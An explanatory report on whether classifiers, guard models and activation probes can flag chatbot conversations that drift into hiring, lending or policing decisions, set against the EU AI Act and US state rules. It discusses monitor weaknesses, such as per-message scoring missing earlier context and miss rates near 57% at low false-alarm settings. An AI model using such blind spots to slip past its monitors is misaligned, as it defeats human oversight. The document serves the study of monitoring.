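# Can classifiers reliably detect that a conversation has drifted into high-stakes territory?

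## The detection task and the law behind it

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational program that is built on a large language model and not sold for any particular task. People use the same chat window to draft letters, plan meals and debug code, and some also use it to help decide whom to hire, lend to or suspect of a crime. Lawmakers regulate software for those decisions more strictly than other software because a bad answer can deprive someone of a job, a loan or their liberty.

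A classifier is a program that scores a text and flags it when the score reaches a chosen level. Chatbot companies already use classifiers to detect other things, such as requests for help with weapons. The question here is whether a classifier could also detect when a conversation moves from ordinary use into a decision about a person, and how often it would miss that change. No published study appears to have measured this directly for employment, credit and law enforcement, so the answer has to rely on related evidence.

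### A conversation that drifts

In an invented example, the manager of a warehouse near Antwerp asks a chatbot to tidy up a job advertisement for a shift supervisor. In her second message she asks for a shorter, friendlier version, in her third she asks what shift supervisors in the region usually earn, and in her fourth she asks for ten interview questions about handling conflict in a team. In the fifth she pastes in the CVs of three applicants, Amira Haddad, Jonas Peeters and Lena Vos, and asks for all three in the same layout. In the sixth she asks for a two-line summary of each person's experience. In the seventh she asks whether anything in these histories should worry an employer, and the chatbot points to an eleven-month gap in Vos's record. In the eighth she writes that she has time for two interviews and asks the chatbot to rank the three applicants. It ranks Haddad first, Peeters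 second and Vos third, and Vos gets no interview.

By turn 8 (a turn is one user message and its reply), the manager is making high-stakes use of the chatbot, meaning that she is using it to inform a decision about a person in employment, credit or law enforcement. She was not doing this at turn 1, and she never announced the change and may not have noticed it. This unannounced change is called drift, and its onset is the first turn at which the conversation counts as high-stakes use. Turn 7 is a reasonable choice of onset here because it contains the first request for a judgement on the applicants, though a strict reader could pick turn 6 and a lenient one turn 8.

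Several people have reasons to want the onset flagged. The chatbot's maker may have promised that its product does not rank job applicants, and needs a way to keep that promise. The manager may have legal duties that begin when she uses software to select staff. Vos has an interest too, although she will probably never learn that a chatbot was involved. The timing matters to all of them because a flag at turn 7 allows a warning or a refusal before the ranking exists, while a flag after the reply at turn 8 can only help someone review what happened.

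### What the EU AI Act attaches to purpose

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places extensive duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight and accuracy. (A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market; a deployer is an organisation that uses it in its work.) A system can be classed as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, where point 4 covers employment. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) read point 4(a) as covering any AI agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates, however its provider describes the technology. In a European Commission example that supports this reading, caseworkers at an employment agency rely on a system that ranks candidates for vacancies. The Commission places the system under point 4(a) and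 denies it the exceptions that Article 6(3) allows for some Annex III systems.

Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons but, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Point 6 covers law enforcement, but only uses by the authorities or on their behalf. The Act bans some police uses rather than classing them as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists individual crime prediction among the banned practices. Police often start by using language models for more routine tasks. Nannini and colleagues cite a mapping of criminal justice in England and Wales, where the Act does not apply, that counted 61 AI tools across 45 police forces. About a third used large language models, mostly to summarise, transcribe and look things up, which are the policing equivalents of turns 5 and 6.

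"High-risk" is thus a narrower idea than high-stakes use, and it describes a system rather than a conversation. The legal class follows from the system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The Act calls a predictable use outside that purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The definition of intended purpose doesn't depend on what happens in any one chat, so the chatbot has the same legal class when the manager asks for her ranking at turn 8 as it had at turn 1.

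It is hard to say what a chatbot is for when its maker sells it for everything. This familiar difficulty appears, for instance, in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report on systems that change after release. The European Commission gave a provisional answer in May 2026, in paragraph 12 of the general principles that open its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would read the intended purpose as including those uses. It would then count the system as high-risk, particularly where the uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote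 it. If the maker of the Antwerp manager's chatbot forbids hiring decisions in its terms but advertises with a picture of a recruiter comparing CVs, the prohibition counts for little. The Commission expects clear and concrete limits that are consistent across all the provider's materials.

Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer or other third party can take on the provider's obligations by changing the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. It is unclear whether the manager does this at turn 8. On one reading, she has only misused the product once, because the provider's documents determine its intended purpose. An employer that adopts the chatbot as its regular way of sifting applicants seems much more likely to have changed that purpose. The general principles do not settle where misuse becomes a change of purpose, and the Commission is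 preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Under paragraph 12 and Article 25 together, whether an exclusion is genuine matters to both the chatbot's maker and an employer who repurposes it for hiring. Article 25(1)(c) applies only to a system that is not already high-risk. If the maker genuinely excludes hiring, the chatbot stays outside the high-risk class, and an employer who repurposes it may become the provider of a high-risk system. If the exclusion is not genuine, the chatbot was high-risk all along and the duties stay with its maker. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, made the distinction matter slightly more. Under the new Article 25(2), the original provider must give a new provider documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that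 its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A clear statement can therefore release the maker from this duty, even though a similar statement may not keep its product out of the high-risk class.

A classifier could serve as evidence for or against the maker here. Nannini and colleagues, writing a month before the draft appeared, advised makers of general-purpose agent platforms either to exclude uses such as employment and credit "contractually and technically" or to design for the strictest tier they can foresee. A program that detects applicant ranking and stops it is a technical exclusion. It would make the use less feasible, which is a factor in paragraph 12, and would show that the maker was serious about its terms. But if the logs contained thousands of flagged rankings and the maker had acted on none of them, they would be good evidence that the use was foreseeable.

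But the draft general principles concern how a provider describes its product, and they neither call for a classifier nor set a miss rate for one. EU lawmakers went further with another provision of the same amending regulation, which bans certain AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" technical safeguards. Recital 12 lists prompt guardrails, content classification and abuse detection as examples. The European Parliament and Council gave no figure for these safeguards either, requiring only that they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A technical standard might eventually set a figure for high-risk uses. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards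 bodies had by then published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the classification rules in Article 6 and the value-chain rules in Article 25 as well as the technical requirements. Systems already on the market by the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which may happen soon for a chatbot whose maker keeps replacing the underlying model. High-risk systems meant for public authorities, including the police, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Where one company develops both the model and the chatbot, the Commission's AI Office will generally supervise that company and can order it to provide access to the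 system and explain it. National authorities will still supervise employers such as the warehouse.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), gave 23 July as the deadline for comments. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), reported that the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but it appears not to have done so by early December. Paragraph 12 could therefore still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but market surveillance authorities will probably start from them.

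### State rules in the United States

American state rules on automated decisions mostly depend on how the employer or lender uses the software, more so than the EU's classification does. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion if it has a discriminatory effect or if they fail to give notice of that use. California's civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a human make one. The state's privacy regulations, which impose duties from January 2027, cover lending as well as jobs, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they may not cover a manager who reads a ranking and then makes up her own mind. Colorado's 2024 statute defined a high-risk system as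 one that, when deployed, makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. Legislators postponed its start to June 2026 and the scheme has remained in dispute, so anyone relying on it should check the text in force. Under the Illinois rule or California's civil-rights regulations, turn 8 can matter legally as soon as the manager acts on it, regardless of the chatbot maker's terms.

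### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose a company tests a classifier on 100 conversations, and careful human readers have already established that 20 are high-stakes and 80 are ordinary. The classifier gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1. The company then picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every conversation that scores at or above it. The invented results below come from applying three thresholds to the same 100 scores.

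| Threshold | High-stakes flagged (of 20) | High-stakes missed (of 20) | Ordinary flagged (of 80) | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 24 | 5% | 30% |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of high-stakes conversations that the classifier fails to flag. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses 4 out of 20. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary conversations that it flags, here 8 out of 80. Changing the threshold to lower one rate generally raises the other. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, catches three of the four missed conversations but triples the false positives. The pair of rates at the threshold in use is the classifier's operating point. A miss rate is not very informative without the false-positive rate, because a classifier that flags everything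 has a miss rate of zero.

Researchers often report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. We can estimate the AUROC roughly from the table. There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one high-stakes and one ordinary conversation, and the three thresholds divide the scores into four bands. The high-stakes conversation is in the higher band in 1,380 pairs and in the lower band in 60, while both conversations are in the same band in 160. Counting each same-band pair as half a success gives an AUROC of (1,380 + 80) / 1,600, or about 0.91.

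The classifier's AUROC of 0.91 means it ranks conversations well, but it misses one high-stakes conversation in five at a threshold of 0.5, and half of them if the company can tolerate only a handful of false alarms. AUROC does not depend on any threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but a regulator cannot tell from it how many conversations like the Antwerp one the classifier would miss.

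Prevalence, the share of all conversations that are truly high-stakes, also matters. It is 20% in the toy test and surely far lower on a general-purpose chatbot. If it were one in a thousand, then 100 of every 100,000 conversations would be high-stakes. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would catch 80 of these and also flag 9,990 ordinary conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The miss rate and the false-positive rate are the same as in the toy test, but reviewers would have many more false flags to check for each correct one. That extra work pushes companies towards high thresholds, which cause more misses.

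Counting by turns instead of conversations may give sharply different results. If the classifier first flags the warehouse conversation at turn 8, it scores a hit for the conversation but a miss at turn 7, the onset. If it flags only turn 4, the harmless interview questions, a count by conversation still records a success, while a count by turns records one false alarm and two misses.

### Where the score comes from

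Three kinds of classifier matter for this task, and they differ mainly in what they read.

A text classifier in the ordinary sense is a fairly small language model with a scoring step at the end. The model breaks the conversation into short pieces of text, called tokens, and turns them into a list of numbers, h, that summarises the whole. The scoring step multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

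score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w stands for the weights and b for the constant. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Developers take conversations that people have labelled as high-stakes or ordinary and adjust the weights until the scores come close to the labels. The classifier runs quickly and takes little compute, but what it can detect depends heavily on those examples. If the training set is full of open requests to rank candidates, the classifier may learn little about a manager who asks, at turn 7, whether anything looks worrying.

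A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to judge another model's conversations. Its input contains written instructions (for instance, to answer yes if the user is seeking an assessment of a job applicant, a borrower or a suspect) followed by the conversation. Before producing an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Some guard models write out their reasoning first, or state a number as the score. Developers can change the definition of high-stakes use by rewriting the instructions, without new training data, which helps while the legal definition is still in draft. Running a second language model over every conversation takes extra compute, so some companies build a cascade, in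 which a classifier that needs less compute screens everything and passes only the uncertain cases to the guard model.

The third kind, an activation probe, uses the chatbot's internal activations instead of the text. As the chatbot's model processes a conversation, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer of the network. A probe takes the activations from one layer and applies the same sort of weighted sum as the text classifier above. It then combines the results for many tokens into one score by averaging them, taking the highest, or learning which tokens deserve more weight. Averaging can dilute a single revealing sentence in a long chat, while taking the highest preserves it but also lets one stray phrase set off an alarm. A probe adds very little computation because the chatbot has to compute the activations anyway. However, only someone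 with access to the model's internals can run one, and a probe fitted to one model generally needs refitting when the company replaces that model.

All three produce a number that looks like a probability but may not be calibrated. If it is, eight in ten conversations that score 0.8 are high-stakes. All three also depend on how much of the conversation they receive. In the last message, the manager mentions two interviews and asks for three unnamed things in order, best first. Read alone, it could come from a journalist choosing among three people to interview for an article. The job, the CVs and the names are all in earlier turns, and a classifier that scores one message at a time never receives them together.

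## Can people agree on what counts as high-stakes?

The toy test assumed that careful readers had already sorted the high-stakes conversations from the ordinary ones. A tester counts a classifier's misses against those readers' labels, so if two readers sort the conversations differently, the same classifier has two different miss rates. Disagreement between readers therefore limits how precisely anyone can measure a miss rate.

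### Pairs that differ by one fact

The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk classification is the most detailed guide to labelling in this area. Its chapters on Annex III contain nearly 150 pages of definitions and examples, including some pairs of examples that differ in only one fact.

In one pair, a recruiter lists the tasks and necessary qualifications, and an AI tool turns the list into a job description. The Commission would exempt this tool from the high-risk class because it hardly affects anyone's chances. If the tool works out the qualifications from a rough outline of the post, it is high-risk, since the qualifications help to determine who gets the job. A tool that then scores CVs against the description is high-risk too. A chatbot user can move from the exempt version to the high-risk one by leaving out the qualifications and letting the chatbot fill them in.

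Tools that handle job applications divide in a similar way. A tool that converts files to another format or sorts degrees into standard categories only prepares for a decision. A tool is high-risk if it scores applicants' suitability, compares their experience with the selection criteria, or draws up a competence profile that affects the shortlist. For the Commission, it is enough that the tool "appreciably influences" the process, even if it doesn't determine who gets hired.

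In credit, the classification may depend on who the borrower is. Point 5(b) covers only natural persons, so it excludes a system that assesses only companies, using their balance sheets and financial statements. Sole traders are natural persons, but in the Commission's view a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business is not evaluating a natural person if it uses only business data. The type of loan also matters, because a mortgage is an essential service under this point but a holiday loan is not. Refusing someone a holiday loan is still a credit decision, so a labelling team has to choose between the legal class and the wider idea of high-stakes use before it starts labelling.

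The Commission considers a police system high-risk if it estimates how likely a detained young suspect is to reoffend. It does not consider a system high-risk if it predicts where and when burglaries will happen without pointing to identifiable people. A system that collects and sorts past convictions and probation reports into a case file for an officer is on the Annex III list but exempt.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

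Several of these examples depend on Article 6(3), which lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though its use is on the list. The system must meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
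- It prepares for an assessment that comes later.

In all of these, the system does not materially influence the decision. The Commission interprets them narrowly. Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" is already a value judgement, and recommending an outcome in a particular case goes beyond preparation.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling, a term the Act borrows from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation or reliability. A program that does this has begun assessing the person, while an exempt program only prepares for an assessment. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement. But the Commission counts a background-check tool as profiling when it gives employers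 risk scores or alerts about things such as unexplained employment gaps. The Antwerp manager received much the same alert about Lena Vos at turn 7.

Legal readers differ on how broad the exemption is. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, see the four conditions as signs that a system poses no significant risk, and note that the Act gives no general criteria. They warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose their risk assessments to stay out of the high-risk class. The Commission's draft would leave less room for this by treating the four conditions as exhaustive, with no separate test of how risky the system is. The provider would still make the first assessment of its own product. The draft is also inconsistent in places. It describes a tool that organises CVs into a searchable database as performing a narrow procedural task, but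 cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. Either condition would exempt the tool, but a labeller who had to name the right one might well be marked wrong.

The exemption also applies to systems, whereas labellers work on conversations or turns. When several functions together influence a decision about someone, the Commission would assess them as a group, and a function that might be exempt alone would lose its exemption. For example, putting three CVs into the same layout is harmless on its own but harder to classify when it is one step in a process that ends with a ranking.

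### What the text leaves out

A lawyer who knows the deciding fact can settle many of these cases, but the conversation often does not contain it. Suppose that Vos, before applying, pastes her CV and the warehouse's advertisement into the same chatbot and asks how well the CV fits the job and where it is weak. The manager could send exactly the same message. The manager's request would clearly count as evaluating a candidate, but Vos's would not. The Commission places tools that help candidates tailor their CVs outside point 4(a) because the candidate starts the process, keeps the results and acts outside the employer's control.

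The same thing happens in the other two fields. Point 5(b) does not cover a tool that tells a loan applicant how particular answers may affect approval, but a loan officer could type the same question as the applicant about the same form. A question about whether a named man is likely to reoffend could come from a probation officer, whose work point 6 covers, or from a worried neighbour, whom it does not cover.

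A classifier has to give identical conversations the same score. If 30 recruiters and 70 applicants sent the same text, and only the recruiters' conversations were high-stakes, the classifier could flag all 100 and raise 70 false alarms, or flag none and miss 30 high-stakes conversations. A perfectly calibrated classifier would give each a score of 0.3, which is the correct probability but doesn't separate the recruiters from the applicants.

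*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in tests of whether probes can detect high-stakes conversations in general. In one dataset, language models used software tools on a user's behalf. A routine request for a stock price becomes high-stakes if the model is supplying live trading information to a financial company, but the text may not reveal this. The paper attributes many of the probes' misses on that dataset to such cases. On a set of social media posts, the probes made the opposite error, often flagging very short remarks without context, such as "What's the schedule?"

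A classifier and a label can disagree for three reasons. The rule may be vague, so that readers who know all the facts still disagree, and only whoever writes the rule can fix that. Context may be missing, so that readers would agree if they knew who was asking and why. The chatbot's maker can try to find out, for example by asking the user or by checking whether the account belongs to a recruitment firm. Or the rule may be clear and the facts may be in the text, but the classifier has misread the conversation, perhaps because a manager asked for candidates "best first" instead of asking for a ranking. This is the only one of the three problems that a better classifier would fix.

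### How often people agree

McKenzie and colleagues also measured how far people agree about stakes. The study's main contributors annotated 20 samples from each of six datasets, with two people scoring each text from 1 to 10. The researchers then split the scores into "high" and "low" at 5, and pairs of annotators agreed 77.6% of the time overall. Agreement was 85% on medical reports but only 58% on a set of prompts that are meant to provoke harmful answers and often require cultural background knowledge. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 58% is barely better than chance, although the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way.

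Researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If each annotator called about half the texts high-stakes, the overall agreement of 77.6% corresponds to a kappa of (0.776 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.55, which people usually call moderate agreement. Agreement would probably be lower on texts from a real chatbot, because the researchers had already dropped texts that received middling scores or low confidence from GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that supplied the study's labels. Also, none of the six datasets focuses on hiring, lending or policing.

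The annotators agreed with GPT-4o more often (86.7%) than with each other, possibly because they made scattered mistakes that the model did not. Suppose that GPT-4o's labels match some common standard, and that each annotator departs from it 13.3% of the time, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree whenever both follow the standard or both depart from it, which happens 0.867² + 0.133² = 77% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate of agreement between annotators. However, the agreement rates would be the same if the common standard were itself wrong.

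Agreement on the Act's own risk classes was no better in a study of facial recognition. Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024), in *ExploreGen*, had GPT-4 generate 138 uses of the technology and classify each under the Act, then asked three compliance experts per use for their own classification. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters, was 0.49. This may overstate the experts' agreement, since they saw GPT-4's classification and reasons before giving their own. The same problem affects the study's main result, that GPT-4 matched the majority of experts on 94.5% of uses.

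One disputed use was identifying suspects in video footage. GPT-4 called it high-risk, because the Act's ban covers only identification in real time. Two of the three experts wanted to prohibit it on privacy grounds, and the third put it in the lowest class because the police need such evidence. All three seem to have judged how harmful or useful the practice was, rather than how the Act classifies it. Labellers of chatbot conversations could easily do the same, especially if their instructions use a word like "high-stakes" without defining it.

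People also struggle to classify systems they know well. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched 11 employees of a large industrial company classify their own AI projects with an online questionnaire, then had another 67 employees use it alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned a question about product-safety legislation that has little to do with hiring, credit or policing. More relevant here, participants in the observed sessions struggled when a system had many functions or undecided features, and several answered a question about prohibited practices based on hypothetical misuse rather than intended use. Both problems are likely with a general-purpose chatbot. The study did not measure accuracy, so it gives no error rate.

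### Language models that apply the Act

If people are slow and inconsistent, a language model might do the labelling instead. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model could sort AI systems into risk classes. They had a model write 339 short descriptions of systems, each written to fit one of four classes: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk. A second, medium-sized model then classified the descriptions using passages retrieved from the Act. It recognised 88% of the 86 high-risk systems, and 82% of the systems it labelled high-risk belonged in that class. These figures imply about 17 false alarms among the other 253 descriptions, or 7%. The model recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk systems and labelled most of the rest limited-risk. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a clear boundary between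 the two classes in the Act.

The 12% miss rate came from a task much easier than reading a chat. Every description stated the system's intended use, its field, its input data and whether the company was a provider or a deployer, all of which a chatbot user tends to leave out. The labels are also not fully reliable. They came from the instructions to the first model, not from lawyers, and Davvetas and colleagues found descriptions that could belong to either of two classes, such as a system that manipulates social media content to influence voters.

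Two other tests compare language models with legal experts on related tasks. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), ten models rated how well 120 excerpts of documentation complied with the Act. The weakest, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached a kappa of 0.62 with the experts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven excerpts. However, the models were rating compliance rather than risk class, and they were again given a description of each system. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested five specialised assistants and three off-the-shelf ones on 110 questions about the Act that experts had written or revised. Only two of the specialised assistants consistently beat the off-the-shelf ones, so buying a specialist legal model will not necessarily produce better labels.

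On this evidence, language models can apply the Act about as consistently as people can, as long as someone has stated the system's purpose. Several of the models in these studies are now well behind the best available. Newer ones should misread less often, but they will still lack any facts the user didn't type.

### How label errors distort a miss rate

Label errors do more than add a little noise to the result. A larger version of the toy test has 1,000 conversations, of which 200 are truly high-stakes. As before, the classifier misses 20% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the ordinary ones. This time the labellers also make mistakes, which are unrelated to the classifier's. They mark 10% of the high-stakes conversations as ordinary and 5% of the ordinary ones as high-stakes.

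The labellers mark 220 conversations as high-stakes, but only 180 of them are. The classifier fails to flag 36 of those 180. It also correctly leaves 36 of the other 40 unflagged, but the tester counts these as misses too. The measured miss rate is therefore 72 / 220, or 33%, while the true rate is 36 / 180, or 20%.

The distortion grows when high-stakes conversations are rare. If the same 200 are among 20,000 conversations, the labellers wrongly mark 990 ordinary ones as high-stakes, and the classifier correctly leaves 891 of those unflagged. The measured miss rate becomes (36 + 891) / (180 + 990), or 79%, although the classifier has not changed. Testing on realistic traffic therefore requires labellers who almost never mark an ordinary conversation as high-stakes, or a second check of every conversation they mark.

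Label errors can also make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose the labellers' only mistake is to overlook 20 of the 200 high-stakes conversations, and the classifier misses the same 20 along with 20 others. The tester then counts 20 misses among the 180 conversations labelled high-stakes and reports a miss rate of 11% instead of 20%. Such shared errors are likely when one language model labels both the training data and the test data. McKenzie and colleagues, who used GPT-4o for both, acknowledge that their probes may have learned its interpretation of stakes. Dropping ambiguous texts before a test probably lowers the measured miss rate as well, since classifiers are most likely to get those wrong.

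### Labelling the Antwerp conversation

How the manager's eight turns are labeled depends heavily on interpretation. The labels below are for high-stakes use, with the Commission's examples as a guide.

| Turn | Request | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tidy up the job advertisement | Clearly out | Improves a text she already has |
| 2 | Make it shorter and friendlier | Clearly out | Changes the style only |
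| 3 | Usual pay in the region | Clearly out | General information |
| 4 | Ten interview questions | Clearly out | No applicant to assess yet |
| 5 | Three CVs in the same layout | Clearly out | Changes the format only |
| 6 | Two-line summary of each person's experience | Disputed | The chatbot selects what to keep |
| 7 | Anything that should worry an employer | Disputed | Asks for a judgement, but not yet for a choice |
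| 8 | Rank the three applicants | Clearly in | Helps decide who gets an interview |

At turn 6, a loose reader would argue that the chatbot is only presenting facts. The Commission accepts that a tool that displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside point 4(a). A strict reader would reply that summarizing a career in two lines requires deciding what matters. If the summary of Vos's experience mentions her gap but omits a relevant qualification, it has already hurt her chances.

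The loose reader has a weaker case at turn 7, because the manager asked what should worry an employer. The background-check example suggests that the Commission would treat a tool built to answer that question as high-risk. The loose reader is still right that anyone could spot an eleven-month gap in a CV, and that the manager has not yet said what she will do with the answer.

Hindsight also affects the labels. A labeller who has read the whole conversation knows at turn 6 that a ranking is coming, and may find the summary more suspicious than one who has read only that far. A classifier that has to raise the alarm in time has only the turns so far to work with, so labellers should commit to each label before reading on.

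The high-stakes part of the conversation begins at turn 6 on the strict reading and at turn 8 on the loose one. On the strict reading, a classifier that flags only turns 7 and 8 is one turn late. It misses one of the three high-stakes turns (33%) and raises no false alarms. On the loose reading, the same classifier is one turn early, with no misses and a false alarm on one of the seven ordinary turns (14%). If testers mark the disputed turns and publish both pairs of figures, a regulator can see how much of the miss rate comes from the classifier and how much from the choice of reading.

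## Experiments that test high-stakes detection directly

The closest published test of whether a classifier can detect high stakes is the study by McKenzie and colleagues that also measured how often people agree about stakes. They call an interaction high-stakes if the context indicates that a language model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, as when a chatbot gives medical or investment advice. This definition is much broader than decisions about a job, a loan or a suspect, because it includes conversations where the user is the person at risk and nobody is making a decision about someone else.

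### Training texts and test sets

McKenzie and colleagues trained their classifiers on text generated by GPT-4o. They first asked it for pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, that varied in subject, kind of user and type of harm. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, while another class loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote short messages that someone in each situation might send, in four languages and several tones. They removed unclear cases and texts that relied too heavily on giveaway words such as "crisis" or "minor", which left about 8,000 texts. These words were a strong cue, since a classifier that only counted words sorted 88.9% of the training texts correctly. The training set covers more than 40 subjects, including finance and business, law and justice, and white-collar work, but none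 is specifically hiring, lending or policing.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on six sets of texts from other sources. GPT-4o labelled these too, and each set contains equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts.

| Test set | Content | Texts | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 1,513 | 23 |
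| ToolACE | Invented conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 804 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |

The study compared three kinds of classifier. The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The fine-tuned classifiers were smaller models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same invented texts. The prompted classifiers, like guard models, answered "high" or "low" to a question about the text's stakes. The researchers tried four wordings of the question and picked one for each model.

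### How an attention probe produces one score

Layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B produces a list of 8,192 activations, a, for each token. An attention probe has two lists of learned weights of the same length, θq and θv. Multiplying a token's numbers by the weights in θv and adding up the results gives a concept score, which is high if the token suggests high stakes. The same calculation with θq gives an attention score, which determines how much the token counts. The probe converts the attention scores into shares that add up to 1, uses them to average the concept scores, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

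share of token s = e^(θq·a_s) / (sum of e^(θq·a_t) over all tokens t)

total = sum over all tokens s of (share of s) × (θv·a_s)

score = 1 / (1 + e^−total)

McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with a request that mentions a jammer, a device that blocks signals. The word "jammer" had a high concept score, but "research" and "purposes" had higher attention scores, and the probe classified the request as low-stakes.

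In an invented example, the concept scores are 4 for "jammer" and −1 for each of the other two words, and the attention scores are 0 for "jammer" and 1 for each of the others. "Jammer" then has a share of 0.16 and the others have 0.42 each, so the total is −0.22 and the score is 0.44, just under a threshold of 0.5. If "jammer" had an attention score of 1 and the others had 0, its share would rise to 0.58 and the score to 0.87, and the probe would flag the same words.

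The researchers also tried five simpler ways of combining tokens. Taking a plain average, or weighting each token by its own concept score, worked almost as well as attention. Using only the last token worked poorly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole text.

### High AUROC, high miss rate

The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on invented texts like those in its training set. It did about as well as medium-sized fine-tuned and prompted models, and far better than a classifier based on word counts. The largest prompted models did better than the probe. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.960 and DeepSeek V3 reached 0.958 when allowed to reason before answering. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.970 in the same comparison without reasoning, although McKenzie and colleagues give its AUROC as 0.929 elsewhere.

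At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe missed 57% of high-stakes texts and the best language-model classifier missed 45%. The probes did poorly at this setting on every test set except the medical reports. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites the study as evidence that probes can "reliably detect high-stakes interactions", which fairly describes the AUROC but not these miss rates.

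A hypothetical test with 100 high-stakes and 100 ordinary texts shows how both results can be true. The table divides the texts into four bands by score.

| Score band | High-stakes texts | Ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 43 | 1 |
| Second | 39 | 9 |
| Third | 13 | 20 |
| Lowest | 5 | 70 |

If the company can tolerate only one false alarm, it must set the threshold at the bottom of the highest band. The classifier then catches 43 high-stakes texts and misses 57.

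As before, we calculate the AUROC by comparing each high-stakes text with each ordinary one, counting ties as half. A high-stakes text in the highest band scores above the 99 ordinary texts in lower bands and ties with one, for a result of 99.5%. One in the second band scores above 90 and ties with nine, for 94.5%. The figures for the third and lowest bands are 80% and 35%. Averaging over all 100 high-stakes texts gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

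The classifier misses the 39 texts in the second band at this threshold, but they contribute almost as much to the AUROC as the 43 it catches. If 20 texts moved from the highest band to the second, the miss rate would rise from 57% to 77%, but the AUROC would fall by only 0.01. Lowering the threshold to include the second band would reduce the miss rate to 18% but raise false alarms from one to ten per 100 ordinary texts.

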